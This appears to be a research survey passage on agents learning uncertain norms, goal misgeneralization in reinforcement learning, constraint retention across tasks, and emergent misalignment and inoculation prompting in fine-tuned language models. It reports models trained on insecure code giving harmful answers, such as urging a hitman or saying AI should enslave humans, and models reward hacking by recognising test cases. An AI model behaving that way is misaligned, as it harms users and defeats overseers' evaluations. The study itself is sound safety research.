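| There was never a ban, and 1% of crossings draw a shout for some other reason | 0.000000009 |
| The ban still holds, and the neighbour shouts at 90% of crossings | 0.0000007 |
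| The ban still holds, and the neighbour shouts at 40% of crossings | 0.0012 |
| The ban lapsed at some point between the first crossing and the last | 0.077 |

The last row assumes a 90% chance of a shout before the lapse and a 1% chance after it, and that the lapse is equally likely to fall in any of the nine gaps between crossings. The sequence is about 65 times as likely under a lapse as under a neighbour who shouts only sometimes. If the four shouts had been scattered among the ten crossings, the inconsistent neighbour would have been by far the best explanation. A learner that stores only totals, such as those in Oren and Meneguzzi's ratio of avoidances to violations, cannot detect a lapse because it doesn't record the order of events.

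A newcomer who arrives after the fourth crossing sees six crossings and no shouts. It would see the same whether the ban had lapsed or had never existed, and more crossings won't settle which. It needs evidence about the time before it arrived, such as an old sign, a worker's recollection, or a habit of going round that is common among long-serving carriers and absent among recent ones. Crossing is acceptable today either way, but a ban that lapsed when the field lay fallow may return when the neighbour replants it, so the learner should keep a record of the old ban and the conditions under which it held.

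A lapsed rule is hardest to notice when everyone still follows it. If nobody has crossed the plot for three years, nobody has had a chance to find out that the neighbour stopped minding two years ago.

### When to comply with a rule that may not apply

An agent often has to act before it knows a rule's scope. Let p be the probability that the rule applies to the present task, V the cost of a violation if it does, and C the cost of complying. Breaking the rule has an expected cost of pV, and complying costs C whether or not the rule applies. The agent should therefore comply when

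pV > C, or p > C/V.

With a violation cost of 50 and a compliance cost of 5, the threshold is 0.1. Applied to a job with crates, the earlier calculations give:

| Evidence | Probability that the ban covers crates | Better route |
|---|---|---|
| Detours in three other jobs, q = 0.6 | 0.82 | Round |
| Detours in three other jobs, q = 0.2 | 0.99 | Round |
| Three punished apple crossings, evenly sampled | 0.015 | Across |
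| Three punished apple crossings, 80% of crossings being with apples | 0.34 | Round |
| Three punished apple crossings, only the apple job watched | 0.5 | Round |

The agent should act the same way at 0.82 as at 0.99, so further observation would be wasted. But whether it tramples the plot depends on the sampling assumption.

Oldenburg and Tan's agents adopted a norm once its probability reached 95%, whatever was at stake. With the figures above, an agent that ignored a norm at 94% would accept an expected loss of 47 to save 5. A threshold based on the stakes also works for trivial regularities. The agent loses nothing by keeping left, so it may as well do so even if this is almost certainly a habit. The calculation goes wrong if V leaves out losses to others, such as the neighbour, who suffers most of the harm from a crossing.

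### Stated rewards and unforeseen settings

So far the agent has been unsure about a rule that it inferred. It should sometimes be just as unsure about a reward that somebody wrote down. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a stated reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and only about the setting for which the designer wrote it. They assume that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the setting they have in mind:

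P(stated reward | true reward, setting) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour that the stated reward produces there).

β measures how good the designer is at choosing the stated reward. The agent uses Bayes' rule to infer which true rewards could have led to that choice.

Suppose the farm manager writes a reward for the apple job of 20 for a delivery and −1 for each step. None of the routes in that job goes near the beehives, but in a later job the shortest route passes right beside them. A manager who cared a great deal about the bees would have written the same reward, because it worked perfectly well for apples. The lack of a penalty for disturbing the bees is therefore not evidence about whether the manager cares about them, and the agent should keep whatever it believed about them before.

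Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot whose designer considered grass and dirt but forgot lava, which was absent from the training environment. Their agent considers a range of rewards the designer might have intended, given the stated one, and picks the plan with the best worst-case outcome across them. In simulations, it generally avoided the lava, while an agent that took the stated reward literally went through it.

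Planning for the worst case is stricter than applying the threshold. Suppose the route past the hives takes 6 steps and yields 14, the detour takes 10 steps and yields 10, and there is a 5% chance that disturbing the bees carries a penalty of 50. The route past the hives yields 11.5 on average, which is more than the detour. In the worst case it yields −36, so a worst-case planner takes the detour, and would do so even if the chance of a penalty were one in a million. The method also requires the agent to recognise that the hives were never part of the apple job.

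Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, take another approach, which doesn't require the agent to infer any rule. While it works on its present task, the agent earns an extra reward for leaving itself able to do other tasks afterwards:

extra reward = β × average of Vᵢ(s) over possible future tasks i,

where s is the state in which the agent leaves the world, Vᵢ(s) is how well it could do task i from there, and β sets the importance of future tasks. An agent that could save time by smashing a gate would lose some of this reward, since some future tasks need a working gate.

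In this simple form, the extra reward gives the agent a reason to interfere with other people. Once somebody eats the last apple, the agent can no longer be asked to deliver it, so the agent gains by snatching the apple first. Krakovna and colleagues therefore count only future tasks that would still have been possible in a baseline where the agent had done nothing. In that baseline the person eats the apple, so the agent gains nothing by preventing it.

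This method protects the ability to do later tasks, which only partly overlaps with following norms. Walking across a dry plot or jumping a queue leaves every later task as easy as before, so the method does not penalize either. It is most useful for preventing lasting damage that no one thought to forbid, and an agent would still need another way to learn about trespass.

### Accumulating caution, and asking

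A common objection to cautious agents is that they end up useless, because almost any act might break some rule. The threshold doesn't prevent this. Suppose a job worth 60 touches on 20 possible rules. Complying with a rule reduces the value by 5, and breaking a real one reduces it by 50. Each rule has a 12% chance of being real, which is above the 10% threshold, so the agent should comply with all 20. That would reduce the value by 100, more than the job is worth, so the agent should turn the job down, even though it expects only two or three of the rules to be real.

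Raising the threshold would let the agent finish the job, but at the risk of harming the neighbours. If each of the 20 rules has an 8% probability of being real, the agent could ignore them all, but it would have an 81% chance of breaking at least one real rule, and its expected loss from violations would be 80. The agent's own experience is also unlikely to make it less cautious, because an agent that always complies never learns what would have happened if it hadn't. It stays uncertain unless it sees someone else break the rules.

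Asking can break this deadlock. If a question costs k and brings a reliable answer, the agent pays k and then complies only if the rule is real, at an expected cost of k + pC. Without asking, it pays pV or C, whichever is smaller. It should ask when

k < min(pV, C) − pC.

With V at 50 and C at 5, the most that an answer is worth depends on p:

| Probability that the rule applies | Most the agent should pay to ask |
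|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.25 |

Questions are most useful near the threshold, where the agent is least sure what to do. In the job with 20 possible rules at 12%, asking questions that each add a loss of 1 reduces the expected total loss from 100 to 32, so the job is worth doing. Asking also reduces the loss on later jobs, because the agent doesn't have to ask again about rules it now knows are standing.

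That saving depends on what the agent asks. "Does anyone mind people crossing, whatever they carry?" settles the rule's scope, whereas a yes to "May I cross with these crates?" covers only one trip and may be a favour. The answer can still mislead, since a carrier who is asked within the neighbour's hearing may give a stricter answer than they would in private. The agent also can't ask about a rule it hasn't thought of, so it still needs other safeguards against unforeseen harm. If each question interrupts somebody's work, k rises with every question, and the agent should keep its questions for rules that are burdensome to obey, have serious consequences if broken, and are likely to come up again.

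## When trained agents carry an old goal into a new task

An agent can ask about a rule, or estimate how widely it applies, only if it stores the rule separately from its current goal. Agents trained by reward alone usually don't. Training adjusts a neural network's weights until the agent earns a high reward, and constraints, goals and incidental features of the setting all end up in the same weights, with no labels to tell them apart. Designers often find out what an agent has learned only when its situation changes.

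### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The paper distinguishes this from a failure of capability, in which an agent in a new setting gets stuck or acts at random.

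In the CoinRun experiment, an agent had to get past enemies and obstacles in a video game to reach a coin, which was the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

In another experiment, an agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so gathering every key was a good strategy. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

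Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found a similar failure in an agent from an earlier project on learning from others. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, with a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow this partner. When the researchers gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and did far worse than an agent moving at random. Its observations included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to detect the mistake.

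| Experiment | Regularity the agent kept | Regularity it should have kept |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Go to the right-hand end | Reach the coin |
| Keys and chests | Gather keys | Open chests |
| Misleading partner | Follow the partner | Visit the spheres in the rewarded order |

In all three experiments, the intended goal was the same in training and testing. The agents had treated an incidental regularity, such as the coin's position, or a useful step, such as gathering keys, as the goal. No agent had to keep a constraint while its goal changed.

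Two other experiments by Shah and colleagues involve something closer to a constraint. In the first, an agent collected apples while monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields to protect itself. It trained in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. This was an error of scope, since shields were useful only while there were monsters. Agents trained in 100-step episodes saw enough of the monster-free period to avoid the mistake.

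In the second, an agent earned a reward for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. The best policy was to hold back when trees were scarce. But at first the agent was so clumsy that chopping faster always increased its reward, and by the time it was skilled, it had cut down every tree in most copies of its world. It learned to hold back only after a long period with almost no reward. The limit on chopping did not affect the reward until the agent was skilled enough to exceed it, so early training contained no evidence of the limit.

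Testing an agent in a new setting doesn't always show which goal it has learned. The CoinRun agent could have been heading right or heading for the wall at the end of the level. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. But the agent's actor, which chose its moves, and its critic, which estimated future reward, had learned different wrong goals from the same training. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, even though the actor kept going past it.

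Langosco and colleagues compare an agent's pursuit of an old goal in a new task to the identifiability problem that Amin and Singh describe for inverse reinforcement learning. Watching someone do a single task doesn't determine what reward they are pursuing. Likewise, training on only one kind of level doesn't determine which goal an agent will learn, so the goal depends on which features the network picks up most easily.

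### What survives a second stage of training

The agents in those experiments trained on only one goal. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) replaced the goal partway through training and measured what remained of the first one.

Their agents moved through random 8 by 8 mazes. Each maze contained a goal object with a colour and a shape, such as a red cross. An agent earned 1 point for reaching it, which ended the episode, and lost 0.1 points for every other step. With three colours and four shapes, there were 12 possible goals. The researchers trained one agent on each, then trained a copy of each agent on each of the eight red or black goals. The main analysis therefore covered 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

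The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, if either. They added a new colour and two new shapes, for a total of 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and ran 100 episodes for each pair.

Nothing in training required an agent to have consistent preferences between these objects. To test for consistency, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess player's rating, and assumed that

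P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the held-out pairs that weren't near-ties. The agents therefore had fairly coherent preferences even among objects they had never seen in training.

Those preferences reflected both stages of training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although the second stage had rewarded neither. Across all the two-stage agents, features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than in otherwise similar agents never trained on them.

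When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature and weakened learning about the new one. An agent trained first on a red object of another shape and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The order of the stages therefore mattered, though Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals had no feature in common.

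The old preferences may have survived partly because they never reduced the agents' reward. In these second stages, the maze contained only the new goal, so an agent that still valued blue diamonds never had one to pursue instead. In the crate job on the farm, by contrast, anyone who keeps bringing goods to the barn will fail.

### A model of how old values persist

Brown and Young also built a small model, which they call latent policy gradients, to predict an agent's preferences from its training history. The agents' networks have 4.8 million weights, but the model describes each agent with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape. It works as follows:

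1. List an object's features as φ, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for the rest. Its value is v = φ · Sw, where w holds the agent's ten numbers. The matrix S, which is the same for all agents, allows some features to have more influence than others and lets training on one feature affect another.
2. If the object is alone in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability e^v / (1 + e^v).
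3. Training on a goal changes w in the direction Sᵀφ until the goal's value is 1/τ, where τ reflects how imperfectly agents pursue their goals.
4. The next stage starts from the w that the previous stage produced.

The change in step 3 is

new w = old w + [(1/τ − v) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ.

In a simple case, every feature has the same influence and none affects another. All ten numbers start at zero, and 1/τ is 1.4, which means that a trained agent reaches its goal about 80% of the time. Each stage then divides whatever value the goal still lacks equally between its colour and its shape:

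| Training | Blue | Diamond | Red | Cross | Value of the blue diamond | Value of the latest goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue diamond only | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Blue diamond, then blue cross | 1.05 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.35 | 1.75 | 1.4 |

In the second row, the agent values the new goal as well as the old one, and when it sees both objects it is equally likely to choose either. In the third row, the blue cross is already worth 0.7 when the second stage begins, so training adds only 0.35 to each of its features. The agent ends up valuing blue more and crosses less than if it had trained on the blue cross alone. It also prefers its old goal to its new one, because the old goal is also blue and so gained value in the second stage. Training on the same two goals in the opposite order would give cross a value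 of 0.7 and diamond a value of 0.35.

With the parameters that Brown and Young fitted to their data, the features affect one another, and agents start with a slight tendency to ignore objects. The model then predicts that an agent trained first on the blue diamond and later on the red cross will choose the red cross 50% of the time, the blue diamond 38% and neither 12%.

The model makes a different prediction if the old goal is present during the second stage but earns no reward. Training then lowers the value of the old goal's features while it raises the value of the new goal's. In the simple case, blue and diamond at first lose about 0.8 in value for every 1 that red and cross gain. A goal should therefore fade if the agent can pursue it in the new task but gets no reward for doing so.

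Brown and Young fitted the model to 298 agents, including some that had trained with an unrewarded object in the maze. It predicted the preferred object in 88% of pairs, excluding near-ties. A version that used only the last stage of training was right in 77%, so an agent's earlier training helps to predict its behaviour. A version that left out the order of the stages was right in 87%, which suggests that order explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

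The evidence comes only from mazes, with one kind of network and one training algorithm. Each agent had one run, with at most two stages. The preference for shapes over colours, for example, is typical of the image-processing network that Brown and Young used. The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, which would not work for a rule such as "avoid the plot unless an animal is loose".

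### Training where the proxy and the goal disagree

An obvious way to prevent goal misgeneralization is to train the agent in situations where the wrong goal leads to bad results. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels made the CoinRun agent far more likely to go for the coin. But they already knew which wrong goal to rule out, and Shah and colleagues point out that designers can rarely foresee every kind of variation that will matter.

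Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study a way to find such situations automatically. They compare the true goal with a proxy, a different goal that usually leads to the same behaviour, and define two kinds of level:

- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal.
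- A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best possible result for the true goal by more than C.

Suppose a mouse has to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. "Reach the corner" is then a proxy for "reach the cheese". Levels with the cheese in the corner are non-distinguishing, and most of the others are distinguishing.

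Ordinary training maximises average reward over a fixed mix of levels, but in practice only approximately. Let ε be how far below the best average reward training may stop, with rewards scaled from 0 to 1, and let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α is no greater than ε, training could stop at a policy that pursues the proxy wherever the agent is later used. If a share β of the later levels are C-distinguishing, that policy's average reward on the later levels is more than βC below the best.

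If 1% of the training levels are distinguishing, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 of its average reward. Training that stops within 0.02 of the best average reward could therefore end with this policy. If every later level is distinguishing with C at 0.9, the same policy loses more than 0.9.

The alternative is to minimise worst-case regret. An agent's regret in a level is the best possible reward there minus the reward the agent gets. An adversary chooses the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains on them. The second theorem is that any policy within ε of the best worst-case regret is also within ε of the best average reward in any later mix of the same levels.

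This holds because the agent can see each level's layout, so one policy can be optimal in every level and have zero regret. A policy within ε of that has regret of at most ε on every level, however rare that level was in the original mix. The mouse that always goes to the corner does not meet this bound, because the adversary can choose levels with the cheese elsewhere and raise the mouse's regret above 0.9.

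Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both approaches in three grid worlds. Ordinary training on random levels learned the true goal only if enough of those levels were distinguishing:

| World | Proxy | Share of distinguishing levels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Gather keys | About 10% |

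They also tried two methods that use regret. The first stores the levels where the agent's regret seems highest and trains on them repeatedly. The second also makes small random changes to those levels. In the corner world, both were reliable when 1% of levels were distinguishing. When the researchers calculated the true best reward for each level, the second method was robust in all three worlds, even with only 1 distinguishing level in 100,000.

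The best possible reward in a level is usually unknown, so the methods estimate it from the highest reward the agent has earned there. This worked badly for keys and chests, because an agent rarely does well by luck in a maze with few chests. The estimate is then too low, and it looks as if the agent has nothing more to learn from the level. With this estimate, the method that changes levels did worse than ordinary training.

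Choosing training levels by regret gives the agent variation it would otherwise lack. Suppose the barn is at the end of the path in nearly every training level, so "go to the barn" and "go to the end of the path" usually earn the same reward. An agent that has learned to go to the end of the path has high regret only in levels where the barn is somewhere else. The adversary therefore picks those levels, even if nobody has identified the path as a possible proxy beforehand.

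The adversary can still select levels that distinguish the proxy only if the training levels include some or changes to levels can create them. The method also relies on the reward being correct in unusual levels, which is a serious limitation for constraints. If the reward has no penalty for crossing the neighbour's plot, an agent that goes round it has regret in every level where crossing is quicker. The adversary would then select those levels and train the agent to cross. If the reward includes a large enough penalty, the adversary would instead select levels where an agent is likely to cross and shouldn't.

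Unrewarded levels can also provide variation. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained on the usual levels, then continued learning without reward information in levels where the coin was elsewhere. It learned to go for the coin. But unrewarded levels can show only that the coin and the end of the level are separate, not which one the designers wanted, so the agent's learning method has to supply a reason to prefer the coin.

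### Constraints when the reward changes

Researchers in safe continual reinforcement learning study agents that must obey safety constraints while learning a series of tasks. Their experiments address the other half of the problem, whether agents still obey a constraint after the task changes.

In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to turn off a tap, push a button and close a drawer, then repeat all three. Each task had its own reward. In every task, a coffee mug stood between the arm and its target, and the constraint was not to tip it. The cost at each step was the mug's tilt in degrees.

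One of the methods they tested, Safe EWC, combines two mechanisms. It subtracts five times the cost from the reward, and it discourages changes to weights that mattered in earlier tasks by adding a penalty

Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

Here θᵢ is a weight's present value, θᵢ* is its value at the end of an earlier task, Fᵢ measures how important it was there, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The results for five of the methods were:

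| Method | How it works | Task success | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Learns from the task reward alone | 89% | 112,000 |
| PPO+EWC | Also protects weights from earlier tasks | 88% | 130,000 |
| CPO | Limits the expected cost | 85% | 69,000 |
| Safe EWC | Subtracts the cost and protects weights | 14% | 25,000 |
| CPPO-PID | Keeps adjusting a price on the cost | 1% | 18,000 |

CPO's violations rose sharply when the task changed from the tap to the button, although the constraint stayed the same. The agent may have forgotten the constraint, or it may never have learned to reach the button without hitting the mug. Violations rose again when the agent returned to the button later in the series, which is better evidence of forgetting because the agent had already trained on that task.

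Safe EWC had no such rise, but it completed only 14% of its tasks. Its low cost may partly reflect inactivity, since an arm that barely moves won't tip a mug. The costs also varied so much that the standard deviation was larger than the average for most of the methods.

Coursey and colleagues found a better trade-off with a simulated running robot that had to stay below a speed limit while the researchers removed and restored its legs. Safe EWC earned 1,631 points with a safety cost of 393, while PPO earned 2,079 points with a cost of 7,368. PPO+EWC had a cost of 6,423, so protecting old weights did little to preserve the constraint when the original training had ignored it. The robot's body changed, but its goal was always to run forwards.

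The agents that learned from the cost, such as those trained with CPO and Safe EWC, kept learning from it in each new task. Their results therefore show how well an agent obeys a constraint while the designers still enforce it, which is easier than continuing to obey it after they stop.

Another approach is to store the constraint outside the policy that learns the task. Grbic and Risi (2021), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, warn that an agent may forget how to avoid hazards when it trains on a new task. They trained a separate "instinct" network in a task where mistakes did no harm, then used it to protect new policies learning other tasks with the same kind of hazard. The agent's final action was

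m × (policy's action) + (1 − m) × (instinct's action),

where the instinct network chose m, between 0 and 1. Its training rewarded it for progress towards the goal and for keeping m high, but punished it heavily when the agent entered a hazard. It therefore learned to intervene only near hazards. New policies with this protection committed significantly fewer violations than policies that had only practised an earlier task with hazards.

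A carried-over safety module can also be slightly wrong for its new task. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), an agent that had learned about dangerous states while pressing buttons applied that knowledge to a task of reaching a location. With the knowledge fixed, it satisfied the constraint sooner than an agent starting from nothing, but ended up performing worse because the dangerous states were distributed differently. When the agent could adjust the knowledge to the new task, it had both the faster start and the better final performance.

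*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright, 2020) comes closest to testing a reversed goal. In its grid world, patterns of living cells grow and die. The agent has to remove unwanted cells in one task and create new ones in another, and in both it should avoid disturbing the rest of the grid. A separate safety agent learned only to avoid these side effects, and the task agent received a penalty for choosing actions that differed too much from the safety agent's.

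Miret and colleagues trained a safety agent on levels where the task was to remove cells, then used it without further training to guide an agent whose task was to create cells. They also did the reverse. Task scores and side effects were both competitive with those of agents penalized directly for side effects. The constraint still worked when the goal was nearly reversed because the designers had separated the two beforehand. Each task agent learned its task from scratch, so the experiment didn't test whether one policy could drop an old goal and keep a constraint.

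None of these experiments reverses an agent's goal and then measures both what remains of the old goal and what remains of the constraint. On the farm, such a test would train an agent on the apple job with a penalty for crossing the plot, then retrain it on the crate job without the penalty. It would have four possible results:

| Where the crates end up | Route | What the agent kept |
|---|---|---|
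| At the trees | Round the plot | The constraint only, as intended |
| At the trees | Across the plot | Neither |
| Back in the barn | Round the plot | Both |
| Back in the barn | Across the plot | The old goal only |

### Whether a surviving value is a goal or a constraint

The results of that test would still need interpretation. Suppose an agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses visits a blue diamond first when both are present. It may still have blue diamonds as a goal, or it may have learned to pursue red crosses but touch any blue diamond on the way. Brown and Young recorded only which object the agent reached first, which is consistent with both explanations.

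Some changes to the maze would help to separate them:

| Change | If blue diamonds are a goal | If touching them is a requirement on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Let the episode continue after the diamond | The agent may stop or look for another diamond | It goes on to the cross |
| Remove the cross | It still goes to the diamond | It has no reason to go there |
| Remove the diamond | It may search for one | It goes straight to the cross |

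Making the diamond harder to reach would be less useful, because it would show how much the agent gives up for the diamond, and an agent can give up a lot for either a goal or a constraint. The tests in the table work only for requirements that depend on having another task, not for obligations that create a goal of their own, such as the cleaner's duty to clean the river in Oldenburg and Tan's world.

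Shah and colleagues define an agent's goals entirely by its behaviour. An agent has a goal in a setting if it performs the corresponding task well there without further training, whether or not its network represents the goal. On this definition, an agent can have several goals at once and different goals in different settings, so its behaviour doesn't reveal a unique objective.

We also can't tell from an agent's behaviour whether anyone requires it. A preference for blue diamonds that survives ten changes of task is as persistent as a standing constraint, but it is left over from an old task. The difference is in what the designers or the community want, and an agent trained by reward learns what they want only if it affects the reward.

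Brown and Young's model suggests that the same process determines whether goals and constraints survive. If their results also hold for things an agent has learned to avoid, a habit will persist when the new training doesn't work against it and fade when it does. Retraining on the crate job would then remove the habit of bringing goods to the barn, because that habit fails every time. Without a penalty for crossing the plot, retraining would also weaken the habit of going round it, because crossing saves four steps. If the new job never took the agent near the plot, the agent might go on avoiding it, but only because crossing had never been a useful shortcut in that job.

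## When a language model generalises a lesson from one training task

In the maze experiments, the preferences that survived a change of task were still about the colours and shapes of the training goals. Language models can generalise much more broadly. Developers adapt them by fine-tuning, which is further training on example requests and answers. Fine-tuning on one narrow kind of answer sometimes changes how a model answers questions on entirely different subjects.

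### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the best-known case, which they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests that didn't mention security, each paired with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it.

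As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. The researchers then asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model grade the answers for harm. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers 20% of the time, including advice to hire a hitman and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. After fine-tuning, the later GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers about 50% of the time.

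Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. These answers were harmful in many unrelated ways, whereas the CoinRun agent competently pursued one wrong goal.

Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models on secure code, and on the same insecure code with the user requesting it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Neither produced a similar effect. The second comparison is more informative because the model learned to produce the same code as in the original experiment. They suggest that the apparent intent matters. A programmer who hides a flaw in someone's code is probably willing to harm people in other ways, whereas one who writes a flawed example for a teacher is being helpful.

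Similarly, suppose a newcomer on the farm sees a worker cross the neighbour's plot on an errand for the neighbour. A newcomer who knows about the errand has no reason to cross on other days, but one who doesn't may conclude that the worker ignores property rights in general.

Newer models differ greatly in how far such lessons spread. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models with downloadable weights on 13 datasets, including insecure code and bad financial advice. They tested each for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, and left out test items on the same subject as the training data. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, their measure is

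Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r).

A rise from 20% to 60% gives a Δ of 0.5. The average Δ across behaviours and datasets was 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B, between 0.20 and 0.31 for five other models, 0.08 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Δ was near zero for models trained on harmless answers to the same requests. Ministral also lost almost 7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect incompetence. Qwen's Δ may be so low because the fine-tuning method changed fewer parts of its network.

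Training on insecure code had little visible effect on these eight models. Their average rate of bad answers to the original eight questions was 0%, although discrimination rose (Δ = 0.18). GPT-4o's dramatic answers are therefore a poor guide to how other models will behave, and the original questions can miss changes that a broader test detects.

### What the request changes

Later work also revised the result for requested code. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, repeated that training with GPT-4.1 and again found almost no bad answers to the standard questions. When they reworded the questions to resemble the training requests, with a mention of class materials and legitimate purposes, the rate of bad answers rose to 7.1%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wording, and GPT-4o trained on requested insecure code reached only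 0.3%.

The bad answers were about subjects such as the roles of men and women, not code, so the request had limited the contexts in which the misconduct appeared but not the subjects it affected. In the terms used for the farm, the lesson the model learned had a narrow scope over settings and a wide scope over acts.

Something similar happens with reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. For example, a program might recognise the test cases and output the expected answers. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied models that learned to reward hack in the kind of reinforcement learning that Anthropic uses for its products. According to Dubiński and colleagues, misaligned behaviour spread from the hacked tasks to ordinary conversation and to agentic tasks, where a model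 carries out a series of actions.

Anthropic's researchers then gave the models safety training on conversations. Misalignment disappeared from the conversational tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some agentic tests. The safety training had a limited scope too. A developer who tested only conversations would have missed the remaining misalignment.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

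If a request can stop misconduct from spreading, developers can add one on purpose. This is inoculation prompting:

1. Identify the unwanted behaviour in the training examples.
2. Add an instruction to each request that asks for this behaviour.
3. Fine-tune the model on the new requests and the original answers.
4. Leave the instruction out when people use the model.

Two papers introduced the method in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen-2-7B, on programming answers that passed the one test in the request and failed all others. Some training runs included an instruction to write exactly that kind of code. When tested without the instruction, models from those runs hacked less and solved more problems than models trained without it. With two of the instruction's four wordings, they did better than the original model,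 although every training example was a hack. The examples probably still taught correct syntax and how to follow instructions.

The method also worked on a coincidental pattern in the training data. Wichers and colleagues trained a model to score restaurant reviews on data where every review that mentioned ambience had a high score. During training, they instructed the model to score such reviews higher. They then tested it on reviews with the opposite pattern. The best instruction they tried recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading pattern.

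In a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capitals. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. The instruction determined which of the two patterns the model kept.

They also found that training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets. One contained insecure code, another reward hacks, and the third only odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. When tested without the prompt, the models still showed the narrow behaviour from each dataset, so the method had kept them from generalising the lesson without removing it.

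In the reinforcement learning experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues, inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90%. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has begun using inoculation to train its Claude models.

In inoculation, the designer tells the learner that a certain regularity belongs to this task. The farm newcomer had to work out this kind of information from varied tasks. But the designer has to know about the regularity beforehand, just as Glazer and colleagues had to know the task reward before they could separate it from the common-sense reward.

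### Why inoculation works

Tan and colleagues propose that an instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model as a whole. A simplified calculation shows the idea. Suppose the model chooses between behaving badly and behaving well, and its probability of behaving badly is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−z),

where z is its overall inclination. Training on a bad example raises log p, and the slope of log p with respect to z is 1 − p. If the model would behave badly only 1% of the time, the push on z is 0.99. If an instruction has already raised p to 90%, the push is only 0.1, so each example changes the model's inclination about a tenth as much.

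Tan and colleagues tested this with a model they had first taught to associate the name Bob with speaking Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish, nearly as well as explicitly mentioning the language. A similar test with the name Alice and capital letters worked less well. For insecure code, a placebo instruction that resembled a working one but didn't mention flaws gave no protection.

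Wichers and colleagues found that instructions usually gave better protection if they drew out more bad behaviour before training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four comparisons. However, none of the instructions drew any reward hacking from the original Qwen model, yet they still protected it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also reports that inoculation instructions often fail to produce the unwanted behaviour beforehand, possibly because the model refuses. The amount of surprise therefore can't fully explain the protection.

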